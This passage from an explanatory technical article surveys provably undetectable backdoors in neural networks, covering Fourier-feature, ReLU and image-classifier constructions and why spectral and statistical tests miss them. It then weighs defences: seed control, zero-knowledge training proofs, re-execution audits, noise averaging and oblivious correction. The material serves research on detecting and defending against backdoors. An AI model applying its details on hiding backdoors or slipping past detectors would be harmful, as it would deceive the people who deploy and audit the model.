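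The experiment shows that a network can meet the conditions, learn a simple task and carry a working backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the distance between the honest and backdoored networks, so the experiment does not show that this backdoor is undetectable. For 784 inputs and 256 outputs, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.57, and a distance that large would allow a detector to be right up to 79 per cent of the time. At this size, the formula for strength gives only about 0.02, even with no distortion, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful key either.

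A second experiment compared the key with what an attacker could find without it, using a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The key changed the layer's output by a few ten-billionths. The best of three search algorithms found changes of 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times larger.

These keys were much stronger than the statistical guarantee allows. With 30 outputs, the expected number of equally good keys in an honest layer is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. A tester with unlimited computing power could search all 2¹⁰⁰ lists, find the key and be almost certain that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would succeed, but they leave the question open. They also report that every row of one backdoored layer passed a standard test for Gaussian data. This is weak evidence because the test is applied to one row at a time and doesn't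 check for a direction in which all the rows cancel.

### Indistinguishable from which honest model?

In the 2022 and July 2026 proofs, the client prescribes the training algorithm and the distribution of its random numbers, which together define honest training. No such definition exists for a classifier from a public repository, because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

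Two papers from May 2026 present backdoors for image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient test can reliably distinguish a pretrained classifier containing its backdoor from a clean one with random noise in its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* presents a backdoor for two common types of classifier and conjectures that detecting it is intractable in practice.

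The second paper objects that ordinary training would not produce the noisy classifier that the first paper uses as its reference. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the first paper, had already argued that this doesn't matter. The noise hardly changes the classifier's predictions and can't create a backdoor, so any sound detector should classify the noisy version as clean. A detector that flags the backdoored model must then flag clean models about as often. In the experiments, noise changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the noisy and original classifiers agreed on 97 to nearly 100 per cent of inputs.

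This argument assumes that a detector must accept every harmless model. A buyer might not care about false alarms on models that honest suppliers never deliver. If ordinary training does not leave this kind of noise in the weights, a test that recognised the noise could flag both the reference and the backdoored model and still accept ordinary classifiers. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test, though the test would become less useful if honest suppliers had their own reasons to add noise.

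The accuracy figures also weaken the claim for models of this size. On a data set of house numbers, clean ResNet-18 classifiers averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and so did the noisy versions. The backdoored ones averaged 85.2 per cent, so a buyer who knew the normal score would have good reason to suspect most of them. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which is asymptotic. Vision Transformers lost much less accuracy, at most 1.5 points on any of the three data sets.

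*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* uses ordinary trained models as its reference, which is closer to what a buyer needs but makes a proof harder. According to the paper, the Marchenko–Pastur range can't be the standard for trained weights because an eigenvalue outside it could be a learned feature.

That is a good reason to distrust a simple spectral test, but it doesn't show that detection is computationally hard. The tester's problem is partly a lack of information about normal weights, and additional clean models could provide some of that information. The paper excludes this by assuming that the tester has no clean model to compare with and can't train one. That assumption would not hold for a large model repository. The paper also acknowledges that its conjecture is unproven and that the range of backdoor sizes for which it should hold is not well defined.

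Backdoor strength is a problem here too, because the tampering made the trigger much more effective in some cases and hardly more effective in others. With one Vision Transformer, the paper's trigger made the backdoored model mistake cars for trucks 95 per cent of the time, but it also worked on the clean model 91 per cent of the time. For one pair of blood cell types, it worked 89 per cent of the time on the backdoored model and 0 per cent on the clean one.

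Another approach uses program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making a program's workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues note that it can hide backdoors in more general networks, including language models, but that even networks without backdoors must then contain obfuscated circuits. The technique is also far too inefficient for practical use.

### Numerical tests of the Fourier backdoor

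Collins and colleagues built the random Fourier features backdoor with ordinary scientific software and compared it with clean networks. Three of their six tests examined the first-layer weights. Two checked whether individual weights looked Gaussian, and one counted eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range. The other three compared the networks' outputs, including how often they predicted each category and how confident they were. The differences were not significant at the 5 per cent level in any of the six tests.

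The researchers repeated two of the tests on ten combinations of network size and key size, again with no significant result. The networks had 64 to 128 inputs, and the keys involved 5 to 40 of them. The original backdoor did not work perfectly, but a corrected version flipped at least 99.9 per cent of predictions at every size.

These results show that the construction works in practice and that some obvious tests miss the backdoor, but they give little evidence about whether detecting it is hard. The eigenvalue count was bound to miss it, because even with a key of five coordinates, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than 1 part in 10¹⁰⁰. None of the other five tests searches for the secret direction.

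At the smallest size, such a search might succeed. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose five coordinates out of 64. For each choice, a tester could try a grid of perhaps a million directions and look for layers in the weights. This calculation is large but probably feasible on modern hardware. Collins and colleagues state that they chose their sizes for convenience and did not check them against any hardness threshold.

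They also expected detection to become easier as the key involved a larger share of the inputs, but found no such trend. The theory gives no reason to expect one, since the underlying problem gets harder as the key involves more coordinates.

Collins and colleagues checked the sensitivity of their output tests by comparing pairs of clean networks, and again found no significant differences. This shows that the tests rarely give false alarms, but a test that could never detect anything would give the same result. A better check would be to plant a difference of known size and see whether the tests detect it. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that undetectability still depends on the hardness of CLWE, and that they did not test detectors that choose each query based on earlier answers.

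### What happens after further training

Further training can't make a provably undetectable backdoor easier to detect, because the proof covers every efficient test of the original model, including tests that begin by retraining it. But retraining can destroy the backdoor, so a model that remains indistinguishable from an honest one may no longer contain it.

The Fourier backdoor looks fragile if the client trains the first layer, because the half-turn shifts that reverse the cosines must be fairly accurate. If the key has length 8 and training randomly changes each first-layer weight by about 0.05, or 5 per cent of its typical size, each wave's shift moves by about 0.4 turns. That is enough to undo many of the sign changes. Real training does not change weights at random, so this is only a guide to how sensitive the key is. Collins and colleagues did not test the backdoor after further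 training.

The backdoor in random ReLU networks relies on extra variance along one direction, which small random changes would barely affect. But no one has proved that the backdoor would survive actual training.

In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the backdoor can remain even if the client retrains every layer except the first. The first layer maps an input and its altered version to nearly identical vectors, so the later layers' outputs will also be nearly identical, as long as those layers don't stretch distances too much.

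If the client unfreezes the first layer, the theorem no longer applies, but a little fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor without necessarily making it useless. With 10,000 inputs, random changes of 0.001 in each weight would make the key change each first-layer output by about 0.1. That is far more than before fine-tuning, but a random list of 1s and −1s would change each output by about 100.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that one backdoor, a signature check that an attacker can add to any classifier, survives further training. They also show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function and that gradient descent can't change, whatever the training objective. But this backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can query the network without inspecting its weights. A client who tried to fine-tune the converted network would also notice that training had no effect.

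For ordinary image classifiers, the evidence is experimental and mixed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* tested fine-tuning for 20 passes on 1 per cent of the training data. Afterwards, two types of classifier trained on CIFAR-10 still put at least 99 per cent of triggered images in the attacker's category, but the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* found that five passes of fine-tuning did not remove its backdoor, but notes that enough fine-tuning always would, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model.

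## What protects a user when inspecting the model does not?

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent it or make it useless. To prevent one, the user has to control the training, including the random numbers it uses. To make one useless in a finished model, the user can average the model's outputs over noisy copies of an input, or compute each answer from the model's outputs on other inputs. These defences still rely on other assumptions.

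### Why a proof of correct training is not enough

Suppose the bank orders a random Fourier features network from Snoogle, supplies the data and demands a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm. Snoogle then has to prove, roughly, that for some random numbers *r*, the algorithm turns the bank's data into this model.

If Snoogle draws the first-layer weights from its own distribution and trains the output layer honestly, the statement is true and the proof is valid, with the tampered weights serving as *r*. Almost any other weights would also work, since a Gaussian distribution can produce any values, however unlikely.

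The bank therefore needs to know where the numbers came from, which it can't learn by examining them. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), trainers keep a log to show that they did the work, and a statistical test checks whether the starting weights came from the claimed distribution. This test can expose crude substitutions, but if the lattice assumption holds, no efficient test can recognise the weights of the Fourier backdoor.

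### Controlling the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the bank supplies the random numbers, Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly, or several parties generate them together.

The simplest option is for the bank to supply the random numbers used in training. It can pick a short random seed, which the bank and the trainer both expand into millions of numbers with the same public generator. In the networks with proven white-box backdoors, training never changes the first layer, so the bank can regenerate that layer's weights and compare them with the delivered ones. This takes little computing and requires no proof of training.

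The check would stop the Fourier and ReLU backdoors and the ones Bogdanov and colleagues plant in deep networks. Honest versions of those deep networks also contain keys, but Snoogle would be no better than anyone else at finding them. The check does not show that Snoogle trained the later layers honestly. In an ordinary network, training changes every layer, so the bank also needs evidence about the training.

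If Snoogle generates the numbers, it can prove that they came from a seed it did not choose. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the data set and uses it to fix both the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) computes the seed from earlier entries in a public blockchain and the trainer's identity. These schemes target other kinds of fraud, such as false claims about training data and stolen models, but the same idea applies here because fixing the seed also fixes *r* in the statement to be proved. A seed computed from the data is suitable only if someone other than the trainer chose the data.

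Joint coin flipping helps when the parties don't trust one another. Each party picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the string but prevents the party from changing it later. When everyone has committed, they all reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever an odd number of parties chose 1 and 0 elsewhere. If the bank chose 0110 and Snoogle chose 1010, the result is 1100. This result is random as long as at least one party chose its string at random and kept it secret until the others had committed. The parties have to coordinate, and they must treat a refusal to reveal a string as a failed run.

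None of these remedies removes ordinary adversarial examples.

### What it costs to prove that training was honest

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation was correct without revealing private data or weights. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, were the first to apply such proofs to the fine-tuning of large language models with low-rank adapters. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, covers the model's calculations, the gradients and the weight updates. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compiled the costs of this and other systems:

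| System | What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| VFT | One step of adapter fine-tuning | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriDP | Privacy measures during training | Up to 11.2 million | 0.3–8.5 seconds per example |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on an auditor's inputs | 13 billion | 131 seconds for one 512-token test |

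The figures come from different hardware and settings, so they are not directly comparable. With VeriLoRA, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. A 1,000-step run that normally takes two to four minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving.

Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. Proofs also have to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the system can run on one processor only because it handles one layer at a time.

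Adapter proofs take the underlying model as given, so they don't protect users if that model already has a backdoor. Proving a full training run is much harder because training is long and often random, and each step depends on earlier ones, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. Researchers are still working out how to combine proofs of many steps well enough to handle more than "toy training workloads".

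*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by proving only that a model reaches a stated score. This stops a trainer from lying about performance, but a backdoored model can still reach the stated score, as Snoogle's did in the bank's accuracy check.

### Checking by repeating the work

An auditor can also repeat the training and compare results, which takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof. But the results can differ slightly even when the training was done honestly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) controls the rounding so that the results match. This slows training and requires extra storage, and everyone has to trust the auditor. A client could hire two competing providers to audit each other.

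*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead allows small numerical differences when training is repeated. The client publishes the starting model, data, training procedure and randomness in advance. The provider trains the model and commits to a series of saved states. After that commitment, a random draw selects the stretches of training that a committee will repeat. The committee compares its gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, with those computed from the provider's saved states. It rejects differences larger than those previously measured between machines that ran the computation honestly.

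This added 14.3 per cent to the computation on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In most of the Qwen tests, training changed only one part of the model, and that part had at most about 25 million parameters. The check caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, such as skipping some of the data.

Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who altered the gradients to change chosen predictions. Without the check, the attack changed 86 of 100 predictions. When they limited the attacker to alterations small enough to pass the check, it changed none. An accuracy test would have been little help, since in a separate experiment with an image classifier, the attack changed all ten targeted predictions while accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

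These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that no backdoor can get through. The method targets only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and it doesn't cover direct attacks on the optimiser's stored state. It also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the provider wants to make money, because the penalty for failing an audit is the loss of a deposit.

The deposit may need to be large. If an audit has a 10 per cent chance of catching a backdoor and honest providers fail it 0.5 per cent of the time, the paper's formula requires a deposit of about 9.5 times what the backdoor is worth to the provider, minus the payment for the job, even if cheating saves no computing costs.

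With trusted hardware, a protected part of the chip runs the training and certifies what it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this option as fast, but the user has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the protected area.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Controlling the training is no use for a model that already exists. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that the user applies each time the model runs. Suppose the model *h* gives each application a score between −1 (refuse) and 1 (approve). The user replaces the score with an average over noisy copies of the application:

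$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+t)].$$

Each coordinate of the noise *t* is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The 2022 theorem guarantees that, for any two inputs,

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The constant *e*√2 is about 3.84. The bound on how far a trigger can move the score holds for every model, even a maliciously designed one. It grows in proportion to the trigger's length, so the user needs to know how long a trigger could be.

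The theorem also limits the increase in average error to 2*L*σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates and *L* is the most that the correct score can change per unit of distance. This bound assumes that the correct score varies smoothly and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region. A user who doubts these assumptions can measure the averaged model's accuracy directly.

Suppose an application has 100 coordinates, each ranging over several thousand units, and *L* is 0.0001. Scores run from −1 to 1, so a score can change by at most 2.

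| Noise σ | Most a trigger of length 1 can change the score | Most a trigger of length 50 can change the score | Limit on added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 2 (no protection) | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.0 |

Noise with σ = 10 protects the bank well against a trigger of length 1 with little loss of accuracy, but it guarantees no protection against a trigger of length 50. Raising σ to 500 restores the protection, but the guaranteed accuracy is useless because a model that always output 0 would have an average error of at most 1.

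The guarantee is also too weak for the one-pixel triggers in the CIFAR-10 experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a trigger can move an image by about 1.7, and the theorem requires a σ of about 13 to limit the change in score to 0.5. The theorem's constant of 3.84 is loose, and a direct calculation gives 0.8. But that still requires a σ of about 2.8, which is enough noise to obscure the picture. Less noise might disrupt a particular trigger in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

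Goldwasser and colleagues describe one setting in which the trade-off is favourable. If the correct score changes by at most *d*<sup>−3/4</sup> per unit of distance and the model's average error is ε, setting σ = ε*d*<sup>1/4</sup> keeps the averaged model's error to at most 3ε. For inputs made of 0s and 1s, an attacker would then have to change on the order of √*d* coordinates to affect the score drastically. But if ε is 0.05, the stated bound doesn't cover a change to even one coordinate until *d* reaches about 9 billion.

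Averaging also takes more computing. Under the standard bound, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model per input. That may be acceptable for a small loan classifier, but it would be a lot of computing for a large model.

### Correcting answers without detecting the backdoor

Noise averaging uses only inputs near the one the user cares about, so if the model is wrong throughout that neighbourhood, the average will be wrong too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's answers to random inputs from the whole input range, where a model that is accurate on average is usually right.

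The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, but answers a random 15 per cent of questions wrongly. To find 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8 and 4 − 8. The correct answers are 1 and 6, which the user then asks the program to add, giving 7. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if the program always gets 3 + 4 wrong when asked directly.

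To use this on a machine-learning model, the user needs to know something about the structure of the task. The simplest case is a score that is close to a linear function of the inputs. For a given application, the user draws a random line through it and picks two other points on the line, chosen so that each on its own is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The user then extrapolates from the model's scores at these two points to estimate the application's score.

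Suppose the model outputs 10 for a point at distance 4 from the application and 13 for a point at distance 10. The score rises by 0.5 per unit, so extending the line back to distance 0 gives a corrected score of 8. A trigger that would make the model output 50 for the application itself has no effect, because the user never runs the model on that input. Repeating the process on several lines and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

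For every input, the corrected answer is almost certainly close to a reference answer that depends only on the task, so whoever supplied the model can shift the corrected answer only slightly. For this guarantee to hold, the user has to assume that the task is nearly linear and that inputs are evenly distributed over a bounded region with no holes or dents. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with labelled examples.

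Extending a line magnifies errors, so the accuracy requirement is strict. With *n* coordinates, the basic method guarantees a corrected score within δ of the correct one only if the model is within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. For 100 coordinates and a tolerance of 1 point, the model must be within 0.0005 points on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors much less if the noise in the true answers is harmless, but it also needs some labelled examples.

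The same approach works for polynomials, with more points on each line, but errors grow much faster. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 coordinates, they grow by a factor of roughly 700 million, ignoring constants.

For yes-or-no inputs, the method can produce a whole clean model. Suppose an application has 100 such fields, coded as 1 or −1, and the correct rule approves a loan only if two of them, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, are both 1. The rule is then

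$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,(-1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2).$$

The target function is a sum of four simple patterns, each with a weight of plus or minus one half. The user queries the supplied model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds patterns with large weights. An attacker can't hide one of these patterns or add a false one without making the model noticeably less accurate. The user then estimates the weights from labelled examples, builds a new model from them, and discards the supplied one. The new model's distribution is almost the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor.

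This method assumes that all combinations of fields are equally common and that every pattern in the correct rule has a weight of at least some known size τ. It works only if the supplied model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or 0.17 per cent in the example. More complicated rules can have smaller weights, which lowers this limit. For a decision tree with up to seven questions in a row, the weights can be as small as 1/64, and the limit is then fewer than two errors per million inputs.

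Such corrections are worthwhile only if they take less work than training a new model. For decision trees whose depth grows like log *n*, the known way to learn them from random examples takes about *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps, while the correction takes polynomial time. For a linear task, a bank with thousands of old applications could easily fit its own rule instead.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show in the 2024 paper that no such method can help with every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the answers to some inputs can't be used to predict the answers to others. Querying the supplied model is then no better than collecting labelled examples, so cleaning the model takes about as much work as learning from scratch.

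*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) calls this kind of defence the natural response when a user can't obtain representative examples of the trigger. But the 2024 guarantees don't cover image classifiers or language models. Photographs, for example, are not evenly distributed over all possible pixel values, and nobody has a simple formula for recognising a bird in one.

### Outsourced training and downloaded models

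Controlling the randomness and auditing the training best suit a client who outsources the computing but can specify the job. For example, a bank that hires Snoogle to train a model can fix the data, algorithm and seed in the contract. If the first layer is frozen, the bank can check that layer's weights directly. If training changes every layer, the bank can pay auditors to repeat parts of the training.

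This is harder if the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, because Snoogle then chooses the design and the training method, and the bank has no independent specification to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Someone who downloads a finished model can't choose its training seed. If the developer drew the seed by a public procedure and saved enough of the training record, others could still audit the run. Otherwise, the user can try noise averaging or correction, both of which need only the model's outputs. Averaging makes sense if any plausible trigger is small compared with the differences that matter to the task, and correction makes sense if the task has a known simple structure.

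A user who downloads a model could also filter the training data for poisoned examples and train a replacement with fresh random numbers, given enough data and computing power. Few users have the resources to do this for a large language model, and neither averaging nor correction has a useful guarantee at that scale, so most have to rely on the developer or on an audit made during training.
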